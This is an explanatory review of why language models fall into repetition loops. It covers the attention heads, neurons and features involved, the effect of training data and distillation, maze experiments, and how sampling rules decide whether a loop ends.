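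The two shared heads suggest how the routes might connect. In natural loops, their contribution jumped only at the second cycle, when the context held two identical passages. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts some other way and activates the copying heads once it has produced enough copies. After the jump, both heads' contribution declined, but the probability of the repeated tokens did not. So, at least for these two heads, attention adding up across copies can't fully explain the rise in probability.

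In a third comparison, Mahaut and Franzon used top-p sampling. Once the context held several copies, induced loops stayed close to the greedy output even at high values of p, while natural loops varied more in what they repeated. This result is hard to rely on, though, because they write in their discussion that sampling tends to change the repeated words in induced loops too.

This evidence is all correlational, since Mahaut and Franzon did not switch off any heads. Two different contexts will always produce somewhat different activity, and a head active in only one condition may not be needed there. If the layer 8 head sustains natural loops, switching it off should weaken them without affecting induced loops. The contrast was also much weaker in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Still, many heads contributed to the natural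 loops, which is evidence against the simplest version of the toxicity theory, in which a few copying heads crowd out the rest.

### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked in the feed-forward networks instead. They studied three English models and one Japanese model, each with roughly two to three billion parameters, and collected 1,000 looping texts from each. In every text they marked the point where the repeated phrase appeared for the second time. For each neuron n, they then computed

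Δₙ = (mean activation over the 30 tokens from that point on) − (mean activation over the 30 tokens before it).

Only a small number of each model's hundreds of thousands of neurons had a high Δ. The top four in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, became more active as the repetition went on. In all four models, the last layer had more of these repetition neurons than any other layer, and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak.

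Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, more than zeroing random neurons did. One text listed things to love about a home, including the garage and the driveway, and then repeated "The driveway?" endlessly. With 600 repetition neurons off, Gemma-2B ended the list after the first driveway and continued with ordinary sentences. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to these neurons and leave the cause of the rest open.

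Boosting the repetition neurons instead of zeroing them increased repetition in texts that had not looped. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the boost, which fits the idea that these neurons promote copying from the context. But boosting random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Boosting 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B made it far worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the added repetition probably comes from general damage. Zeroing the neurons did much less harm, so it gives better evidence of their role in repetition.

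Hiraoka and Inui suggested that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer do the copying. Later work by Doan and colleagues, including Hiraoka and Inui, casts doubt on this division. In the pattern-labelling task with ten examples, zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on patterned examples by 38 to 68 points, while zeroing 250 in the middle layers lowered it by at most 7 points. The late neurons therefore seem to help recognise a pattern as well as copy it.

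Zeroing the late neurons cut repetition in generated text by up to 40%, and zeroing the middle neurons also reduced it. The middle neurons are safer to zero. When Doan and colleagues tested translation into English, zeroing them changed a standard quality score by less than one point, while zeroing the late neurons lowered it by up to 12 points.

Doan and colleagues also switched off the induction heads and the late neurons together. Accuracy on patterned examples fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks, a larger drop than from switching off either group alone. They infer that the heads detect the repetition and then activate the neurons. However, if the neurons only passed on what the heads had detected, switching them off as well should do little further harm. The larger drop fits at least as well with the two groups contributing partly independently. Their positions in the network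 don't show which explanation is right either. Hiraoka and Inui found that induction heads and repetition neurons peaked in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but they saw no strong alignment in the Pythia and Llama models they tested.

### Repetition features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, therefore worked with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, drawn from a dictionary of thousands:

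x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ · wᵢ.

Here x is the layer's vector, b is a constant, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. At any given moment, fᵢ is zero for most features. Researchers boost a feature by adding a multiple of wᵢ to x while the model generates text.

Yao and colleagues studied GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To choose layers, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured which layers most raised the probability of another "Jack" relative to a word like "Jackson". They then boosted the features in those layers one at a time while the model answered questions, and kept each feature that raised a repetition score to 0.4 or higher.

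Llama-3.1-8B's average score on questions that ask for lists was 0.28. Boosting all the repetition features in layer 24 raised it to 0.62, while boosting the same number of other features gave 0.29. Switching the repetition features off lowered the score to 0.19. On ordinary factual questions, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.43 with the repetition features boosted and fell only to 0.17 with them off.

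These results are causal, but the boosting results are less informative about how loops arise. Yao and colleagues had selected the features because boosting them increased repetition, so it is unsurprising that boosting them again did the same. The score is also a loose measure of looping, because it counts every word that occurs more than once. Many of the features that turned up repeatedly were related to names, times or mathematics, and strongly boosting a feature related to names could fill a text with repeated names without showing how loops arise on their own. Switching the features off is more informative because it reduced repetition that the model had produced by itself, though mostly on the list questions, where there was more repetition.

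*Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined loops that a model had produced spontaneously and identified the features whose activity increased most. One of them rose sharply around the start of a loop and stayed near zero in a response that didn't loop. Amplifying such features increased repetition in normal responses, and suppressing them reduced it in responses prone to looping. The same features were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, or when it reproduced the options of a multiple-choice question, although the researchers had expected harmless repetition to use different ones. Like induction heads, these features contribute to ordinary copying as well as loops, so suppressing them everywhere could interfere with both.

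### Attention and the stored context

For every token, each attention head computes a key, which determines how well later tokens match it, and a value, which holds what the head reads there. The program stores both in the key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how heads use the cache during a loop and then deleted parts of the cache.

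The attention maps come from selected heads in layers 16 and 20 to 22. During loops, they show narrow stripes of attention on a short stretch of repeated text. This evidence is correlational and comes from only a handful of heads. It does not show how many heads behave this way, or whether they start focusing on the repeated text before or after the loop begins.

Xu, Wu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a loop is stable. In many models, the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them and not on their absolute positions. Suppose the text repeats every P tokens. The situation at step t is then almost the same as it was P steps earlier, so the score between the current token and position i satisfies

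score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P).

Once the text is repeating, the attention heads read nearly the same information as they did one cycle earlier, and the model predicts nearly the same next token. This helps explain why a loop persists, but not why it starts.

A full cache can hardly be a separate cause of loops, although some researchers argue that reusing it reinforces them. It only saves computation, and the repeated tokens would be in the context anyway. A cache with limited room could make loops worse if the program keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are likely to be the repeated ones. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 93.5% of runs with a full cache, 99.8% with a limited cache that kept the tokens with the most attention, and 97.2% with one that kept only the first and latest tokens, regardless of attention. Much of the small increase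 may therefore come from limited memory alone.

LoopGuard, a remedy from Xu, Wu and colleagues, monitors the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. When signs of a loop persist, it deletes the repeated blocks from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and part of the recent text that doesn't repeat. They tested it with greedy decoding on two sets of prompts they designed to provoke loops. One asked for long lists in a strict format, and the other told the model to keep revising and expanding an interpretation without end. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs with a full cache, and in 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard.

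This is causal evidence that the stored copies help sustain a loop. Pruning the cache all the time, instead of waiting for signs of a loop, still left 79.8% of runs looping, so losing part of the context is not enough by itself to stop the loops. But no variant removed an equal amount of unrepeated text at the same moments, so the results don't show whether it matters that the deleted text was repeated. One deletion was often not enough, since LoopGuard intervened nearly five times per text on average. The tests covered only two small models. They counted a run as a loop only if it used almost all of its 2,500 tokens, so the rates measure lasting loops, not brief ones.

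### Editing one neuron

The interventions described so far change a model only while it is generating text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed the parameters permanently. They worked on four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to loop when listing many facts. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry.

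Lazaridis and colleagues looked for candidate neurons by recording one looping output per model and estimating how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the repeated token. They then tried editing the candidates and selected edits by counting loops in 128 complete outputs per model. These outputs came from eight prompts with eight random seeds each, with the model's reasoning mode on and off. They then tested the selected edits on new seeds and six other prompts, four of which were rewordings of earlier ones.

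In E2B, setting the three neurons in layer 10 most suspected of causing loops to zero reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4. Reversing the sign of one of them removed all 13. The result did not generalize well to the held-out prompts.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 selection outputs | Loops in 96 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | one neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | one neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
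| E4B | three neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | three expert blocks switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

(The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many separate feed-forward blocks, or experts, so the researchers edited those instead of single neurons.)

On the held-out prompts, the one-neuron edit fixed five loops and introduced three new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of outputs that ended naturally also fell, from 90 to 81 out of 96. The two-neuron edit did better on loops but made the lists less complete. The most convincing result is for E4B, where a three-neuron edit removed most of the loops and left the lists about as complete as before.

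Lazaridis and colleagues compared each edit with five random edits of the same size and kind in the same layers. The E4B edit beat all five with reasoning on and with it off. The two-neuron E2B edit beat them all only with reasoning off, and the 31B edit only with reasoning on. For the 26B model, the chosen edit was no better than the random ones, so there is no good reason to think the three experts have a special role in loops. All the held-out loops came from the four reworded prompts, so the benefit may not extend to other tasks.

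The search also didn't identify a fixed set of loop neurons. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the analysis on six other looping outputs per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they originally chose. In E2B, the signal for the repeated token was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the edits that worked were in layers 10 and 12. This seems to conflict with the results of Hiraoka and Inui, who found repetition neurons whose distribution across layers hardly changed with the number of texts used. But Hiraoka and Inui averaged over up to thousands of loops, which would pick out neurons that are active in most of them, while Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to a single loop. A model could have some neurons that respond to repetition in general and still depend on different neurons in each loop.

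The approach partly worked in another model family. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons lowered the number of looping outputs on 400 new prompts from 181 to 104, according to one of two detectors. It stopped 111 loops and introduced 34. Of the 111 outputs that no longer looped, 57 ended naturally and 54 still ran to the token limit.

When allowed to generate longer outputs, the edited 26B and 31B models often moved from exact repetition to endless self-correction. The 31B model could generate thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode, rejecting it, stating that it was looping, and starting over. Lazaridis and colleagues think the likely cause is that the model cannot recall a fact, and an edit that suppresses repetition would not supply it.

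## Why training produces loops and what starts them

A network develops copying circuits and repetition neurons during training, without anyone designing them. Its parameters start out random, and training adjusts them to predict a large body of text. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Training lowers the average loss, so it strengthens copying wherever copying makes real text easier to predict. This explains why models can copy, but not why they copy so much more than people do or what makes a particular output start to loop.

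### Repetition in the training text

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) proposed an early theory that loops come from the structure of language itself. They approximated a language model by one in which the next word depends only on the current word. Greedy decoding in such a model must either stop or loop, because it always follows a given word with the same next word. Once any word repeats, everything after it repeats too.

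With sampling, a loop depends on how easily the text gets back to an earlier word. Fu and colleagues put the transition probabilities in a matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ is the probability that word j follows word i, and defined an average repetition probability

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ.

The sum covers loops of every length k. The trace, tr, adds up the chances of each word leading back to itself, and the exponent is 2k because the text has to go around the loop twice. ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word.

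They concluded from an upper bound on R that loops come from high-inflow words, meaning words that many other words predict strongly. A text keeps returning to such a word and can then follow it with the same words as before. To reduce repetition, they merged pairs like "involved in" into single vocabulary items, so that fewer separate words would lead to "in". On Wikipedia text, repeated fragments made up 29% of the output with merged pairs, compared with 32% to 41% for ordinary sampling methods tuned to similar predictability. Human raters gave the merged version and top-p sampling almost the same score for repetition, 3.40 and 3.38.

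The rising curves that Xu and colleagues later measured contradict this theory. Fu and colleagues extended their analysis to models that use more context, but assumed the extra context changes the transition probabilities by random amounts that average to zero. Self-reinforcement shifts the probabilities in the same direction with every copy, so the extension doesn't cover it.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of loops in the repetitions in the training text. These repetitions are often good writing. In one Wikipedia passage, for example, major generals "wore two rows of nine buttons" and brigadier generals wore two rows of eight. When GPT-2, trained on such articles, continued the passage, it wrote twice in a row that the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict.

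Researchers measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate earlier ones. They sorted the passages in each of five collections by this share, cut each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The sorted parts probably also differed in subject and style, so this correlation alone doesn't show that repetition in the training data caused the repetition in the output.

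Their second experiment is stronger evidence. While training the model on the full Wikipedia collection, they randomly hid repeated word sequences from its attention, so it had to predict the next words without them. For comparison, they hid the same number of random words.

| Training | Repeated word pairs in greedy output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
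| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Human text had 3.6% repeated pairs.)

The results were similar on court opinions and web pages. Because this method leaves the training text unchanged and only stops the model from relying on repeats, it shows that learning to use repetitions is a major cause of loops. The model also predicted real text worse when it couldn't rely on repeats, which shows why it learns to use them in training.

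The benefit of repetition comes mainly from words tied to a text's topic. In a sample of 300 repeated word pairs, almost half were grammatical, and the rest were about evenly split between topic words and stock phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence clearly lowered the predicted probability of topic words but hardly affected the other two kinds.

Li and colleagues used the same approach to test the high-inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered the share of repeated pairs in the output from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only those that also repeated within a sentence affected about a quarter as many words but lowered the share almost as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%. High inflow therefore seems to matter mostly for pairs that also repeat within a sentence.

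They also argued that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. Their evidence for this is weaker. They gave examples in which the model trained with hidden repeats avoided endless loops, but they did not show how its probabilities changed with the number of copies.

Loops became rarer as model size and training data changed together, but two further tests by Li and colleagues partly separate the two effects. In Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters. Further increases helped less and less, and even the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on different instruction datasets, which reduced repetition only when the data contained little of it. After training on the Alpaca dataset, in which 5.5% of word pairs repeat, the share of repeated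 word pairs in the model's output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. After training on instructions built from Wikipedia text, in which 10.3% repeat, the share rose from 47.8% to 54.1%.

### Different models trained on the same text

If the training text determined how much a model loops, models trained on the same text should loop to a similar degree. Nicolás Vera Zúñiga examined a simplified version of this idea in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (September 2026), which covered 17 existing models. Each model started with two random tokens and repeatedly generated the most probable next token, given only the latest two. Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 random starts per model and counted how often the output ended in a single token repeating forever.

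Four of the small models had learned from the same collection of text, the Pile:

| Model | Parameters | Starts that ended in one endless token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |

Pythia and GPT-Neo both use attention, unlike RWKV and Mamba, so attention can't explain the split. Size can't explain it either. All four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, often ended up repeating one token endlessly, while all three GPT-Neo models, up to 2.7 billion, rarely or never did. Both families often produced a line break, but Pythia then kept repeating it and GPT-Neo moved on to something else.

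In the census, the most common final token had very high inflow in 12 of 13 models, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with 50 words of similar frequency, the final token had unusually high inflow in only one model.

Vera Zúñiga says these results can't refute the experiments of Li and colleagues, who changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The census only compared finished models, which also differed in vocabulary, training schedule and the order of the training text. Any of these differences could explain the split. A version of Pythia trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed behaved almost the same as the original, but it was trained on that smaller collection about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

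The test also differs greatly from ordinary writing, because the models have only two tokens of context. When Vera Zúñiga gave models their last 16 tokens as context, four of six no longer repeated a single token endlessly. A two-token window also can't show how a model responds as the number of copies grows. The census is good evidence that something besides the training text affects how models continue short fragments, but much weaker evidence about the loops users encounter.

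The training text and the network partly overlap as explanations, because the text shapes the network. Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), cited in the census, found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed.

### Why a good predictor reinforces repetition

Self-reinforcement doesn't require a flaw in the model. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 repeats one sentence forever. In all other documents, the chance that the next sentence exactly repeats the current one is 0.01. A predictor knows these frequencies and is reading a document in which a sentence has already repeated k times. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is one of the endless documents is

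E = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ᵏ),

and the probability of another repeat is E + (1 − E) × 0.01.

| Repeats so far | Probability that the document is endless | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The probability rises steeply and then levels off, as it does in language models. The predictions are correct, because two repeats in a row are so rare in ordinary documents that they almost always mean the document is an endless one. Real text is less extreme, but it still repeats itself more than it would by chance. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cites earlier findings that the longest repeated stretch grows faster with text length in natural language than in a series of independent random draws.

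But this self-reinforcement wouldn't make loops common. If the predictor generated documents by plain sampling, about 1 in 1,000 would be endless, the same rate as in its training text. A probability of 0.91 after two repeats causes few loops if two repeats rarely happen. This fits the early results on GPT-2 Large, which got stuck in most passages under greedy decoding but, under plain sampling, about as rarely as human writers.

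Loops can be common only if something produces the first few repeats more often than they occur in real text. Greedy decoding can do this, and so can errors in the model's learned probabilities.

### Running out of answers

The Gemma model that gave "Volans" for every constellation after the 47th may have run out of names it could recall. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) proposed in *From Loops to Oops* that repetition is one of several fallbacks models use when they lack knowledge. The main alternative is to make something up.

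Researchers wrote 95 questions with short lists of answers and asked models for up to 25 answers each, more than existed. One prompt, for example, asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The models generated their answers with greedy decoding, and the researchers sorted these into correct, invented and repeated ones. Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but they also invented more. The same shift occurred as a single model trained. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mainly repeated facts, and with further training it invented more and repeated less. Instruction training usually had a similar effect.

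Within a single list, models tended to give correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. The task partly explains this order, since repeats can't come first and a list of 25 colours has to end in inventions or repeats unless the model stops. But the task doesn't require a model to invent answers before it repeats correct ones. The trend with model size persisted when Ivgi and colleagues stopped asking for a specific number of answers. From small to large Pythia models, the average number of repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

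These models are old, and Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty by choosing certain questions rather than measuring it inside the model. Their results still suggest why loops became rarer even though the underlying problem remains. A stronger model that lacks an answer can produce a plausible false one, which keeps the text varied.

### Hard problems and imperfect students

Pipis and colleagues studied what starts loops in reasoning models. They gave nine open models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Under their strict rule (30 tokens, 20 appearances) and with greedy decoding, they found these rates:

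| Comparison | Loops | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 1.5 billion parameters: 76% | 32 billion parameters: 37% |
| Student and teacher | OpenThinker3-1.5B: 30% | QwQ-32B: 4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B on different problems | 20 hard problems: 51% | 20 easy problems: 13% |
| Phi-4 reasoning models | with added reinforcement learning: 45% | without it: 43% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, learned from reasoning written by its teacher, QwQ-32B, a method called distillation. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop as often as the teacher. It looped more than seven times as often, so much of its looping must come from errors in learning. The differences by size and difficulty are consistent with this, because such errors are more likely with small models and hard problems. Pipis and colleagues found the same effects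 of size and distillation on 198 difficult science questions.

Phi-4's reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated phrases such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made little difference to looping in the Phi-4 pair. But this is only one pair of models, trained with a small amount of reinforcement learning, so more of it might still reduce loops.

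Other work supports the general pattern. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a loop differently, as repeatedly resuming from a point that the model has already identified as wrong. It reports such loops in a substantial share of failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems. Larger models had fewer of them, and they occurred under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling. Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of numbers from loops of statements. Number loops were equally common in all the kinds of model they tested, but statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. Before a loop, the model typically produced a surge of sentences reflecting on its reasoning.

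### When going back is easier than going on

The reasoning these models learn from contains many backward steps. Pipis and colleagues proved that a model can become more likely to step back than forward even when its training text usually moved forward.

Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common, and each calls for a different next step. In every situation, the training text takes the right step with probability 1 − p and goes back with probability p. A learner that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives probability q₀ to going back and qᵢ to the step that suits situation i, its average loss is

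−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ.

Since the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest at

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

With five situations and p = 0.3, the learner gives the right step a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and going back a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, although the training text moved forward more than twice as often. If that returns the model to the same situation, it goes back again. With two situations, each forward step would have a probability of 0.35, so greedy decoding would move forward. With three, each would have 0.23, so it would go back.

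The learner has the correct frequency for going back, but it goes wrong because it divides the probability of moving forward among several steps that it can't tell apart. The same division can happen when several steps are all correct. A model listing constellations could give most of its probability to names it hasn't used yet, but if it spreads that probability evenly over forty names, repeating the last name may still be the most probable choice.

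To test this in a network, Pipis and colleagues trained a model with 85 million parameters from scratch on small artificial mazes. In each maze, a start point leads to a hub, and several paths lead out of the hub, one of which ends at the goal. The model receives the maze's connections, start and goal, and must write a route. Its training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the hub is hard, because every other point has one way forward.

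With five paths of four steps each, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With paths of two steps, it learned the right choice at the hub and didn't loop. When the researchers cut the network from 12 layers to two, the loops reappeared, and the model went from the hub back to the start about 10 times on average. With one layer, the average was about 53. This kind of loop can therefore be caused by a problem that training can't solve or by a network that is too small.

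The smallest networks also overestimated the probability of going back, an error that the proof doesn't predict. On average over the routes they generated, the two-layer model gave it a probability of 0.36 and the one-layer model 0.53, compared with 0.3 in the training routes.

In October 2026, Pipis and colleagues published corrected maze experiments because their training code hadn't masked the padding tokens that fill up short examples. They retrained the affected models. Some details changed, including how much the models overestimated going back, but the main conclusions held. The mistake didn't affect the tests of existing reasoning models.

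The same effect is harder to show in real reasoning, where nobody can list all the possible steps or their probabilities. For the problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's response off just before its final loop, then sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but only one of the student's. So the teacher gave far more probability to steps that made progress, as the explanation requires. This evidence comes from only one example and depends on GPT-5's judgement of what counts as an insight.

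### Returning to the same mistake

On the problem about numbers divisible by 22, the same student moved forward but kept making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction. Pipis and colleagues changed the maze to imitate this. Each new training route followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. This isn't hard to learn, since a perfect learner would simply give each path a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the hub.

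The trained model's probabilities were close to correct, with errors of roughly 0.05 in either direction. However, greedy decoding always chooses a path with a probability of 0.21 over one with 0.20. Under greedy decoding, the model visited the path it favoured almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes. When it sampled at the temperatures tested, the errors were too small to matter much, and it reached the goal in about 99% of mazes.

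These small errors persisted between visits, and would have caused few loops if they had changed at random instead. The model's first choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time, and its second choice 60%. Both figures would be 20% if the model ranked the five paths at random each time.

One explanation would be self-reinforcement, in which taking a path makes the model more likely to take it again. Pipis and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole story, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice, yet the second choice persists too. The argument has a gap. The first choice did sometimes change, so a path in second place could have been first, and therefore taken, on an earlier visit. Still, much of the persistence probably comes from the model reading the same maze in the same slightly biased way each time. (Whether that counts against comparing loops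 with habits is a separate question.)

Changing the training routes removed these loops. In the new routes, each path lost 0.1 of its probability once it had been visited, and the unvisited paths gained that probability. The model trained on these routes never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Training text in which a repeated decision leads to a new choice can therefore prevent a model from repeating itself.

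Difficulty and persistent errors can also combine. In mazes with ten paths, the training routes took the right path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. Under greedy decoding, the model still visited its most-visited path 17 times on average and succeeded in only 15% of mazes.

In the explanation Pipis and colleagues suggest, the model can't distinguish the ten paths at first. After following one to a dead end, it can identify that path, and it has learned that routes revisit a wrong path with probability 0.5/4 = 0.125. It still can't distinguish the other nine, so it spreads the remaining 0.875 evenly over them, giving each about 0.097. The path that failed is now the most probable single choice. If this is right, a model can return to a mistake because the mistake is the only option it can identify.

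### From a few repeats to a lasting loop

In the first maze, the model was about equally likely to go back at every visit to the hub, however often it had already done so, which means it looped without self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues then replaced 0.1% of the training routes with ones that only go back and forth between the start and the hub. In the version of the maze where training routes sometimes tried wrong paths, the probability of going back still began near 0.3, but it now climbed towards 1 as the loop continued.

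The calculation is similar to the one for endless documents, with the same rate of 1 in 1,000. An ordinary route goes from the start to the hub with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, so each round trip has a probability of 0.21. After six round trips, a perfect predictor would assign a probability of more than 90% to the route being endless. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn this kind of inference from very few examples. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few highly repetitive sequences in ordinary training text could have the same effect on a language model, but they didn't test this directly.

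Self-reinforcement then made existing loops much worse. In the version without wrong paths, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34, and the success rate fell from 20% to 10%. Self-reinforcement mattered less in the maze where the model kept choosing the same path, and it appeared there only once 1% of the training routes were endless. Under greedy decoding, the average probability of the favourite path then rose from 0.21 to 0.80 by the tenth visit. When sampling at a temperature of 0.2, the model looped only slightly more, because sampling usually broke the repetition before the probability could build up.

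A repetitive context can also make a stronger model loop. Later in the divisibility problem, the student began listing the same sums over and over. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher take over there with greedy decoding, all five of its continuations got stuck in the same loop. It had escaped every time it took over at the first contradiction, before most of the repetition. The teacher may also have found the later step harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated text. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations from the later point made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

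## When a loop becomes permanent and what breaks it

When QwQ-32B continued the same repetitive text, it always got stuck under greedy decoding but often made progress under sampling. Whether a loop ends therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to another repetition and on how the decoding rule uses that probability.

### The chance of one more copy

Let rₙ be the probability that, after n copies of a sentence, the model writes one more full copy. It is the product of the copy probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence. While the loop lasts, the context after n copies can only be one thing, so rₙ is a fixed number for each n. The probability that a loop with k copies survives for at least m more is

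rₖ · rₖ₊₁ · … · rₖ₊ₘ₋₁.

Chen and Wang point out that this holds for any decoding rule, as long as each rₙ is computed after the rule is applied. In a check with real sampling, the formula predicted a survival rate of 0.786, and the observed rate was 0.789.

A loop can last forever only if this product stays above zero as m grows. Under plain sampling every factor is below 1, so the product keeps shrinking, and the question is whether it shrinks all the way to zero. Since −ln r is at least 1 − r, the product goes to zero whenever the shortfalls 1 − rₙ add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, the product levels off at a positive value. So a loop has some chance of lasting forever under plain sampling exactly when

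Σₙ (1 − rₙ) < ∞.

A loop can last forever only if rₙ approaches 1 quickly enough. Suppose the chance of escape after n copies is 1/(n + 1). Starting from one copy, the probability of producing m more copies is ½ · ⅔ · … · m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1). This falls to zero as m grows, so every such loop ends. If the chance of escape is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the product approaches ½, and half of the loops never end.

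A ceiling below 1 guarantees escape. If rₙ never exceeds some r < 1, every cycle has a chance of at least 1 − r of ending the loop, and the shortfalls add up to infinity. On average the model then starts at most 1/(1 − r) more copies, including the one it breaks off. Here are the averages for a sentence of 20 tokens, if every token has the same copy probability in every cycle:

| Copy probability per token | Probability of a full copy | Average copies started before escape |
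|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 500 |

If each token has a 0.9 probability of continuing the loop, the loop lasts about 10 tokens on average. At 0.999 it lasts about 1,000 tokens, and at 0.9999 about 10,000, which is more than many programs let a model generate.

Xu and colleagues found that copy probabilities level off, which would guarantee escape if the level is a true ceiling below 1. Chen and Wang repeated the measurement on eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies, and found a less clear ceiling. The log-odds of the copied token, ln(q/(1 − q)) where q is its copy probability, climbed steeply over the first few copies and in most models were still rising slowly at the end. An experiment of this length can't show whether the shortfalls have a finite sum. But a model's context is limited,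 and if the program drops the oldest text to make room, the loop eventually fills the whole context. From then on, the model receives the same input at the same point in every cycle, so rₙ stops rising. It stays below 1 because the model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability.

Escape can still take a long time. After 200 copies, the median chance of escape per cycle ranged from about 1 in 10 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,000 in Qwen3-8B.

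### How truncation removes the way out

Once the copied token's probability reaches 0.95, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every alternative and rescales that probability to exactly 1. In the example with a copy probability of 0.999, this raises the chance of a full copy from 0.98 to 1. A loop that would have ended after about 50 copies instead never ends, provided the copy probabilities stay above 0.95, and self-reinforcement tends to keep them there.

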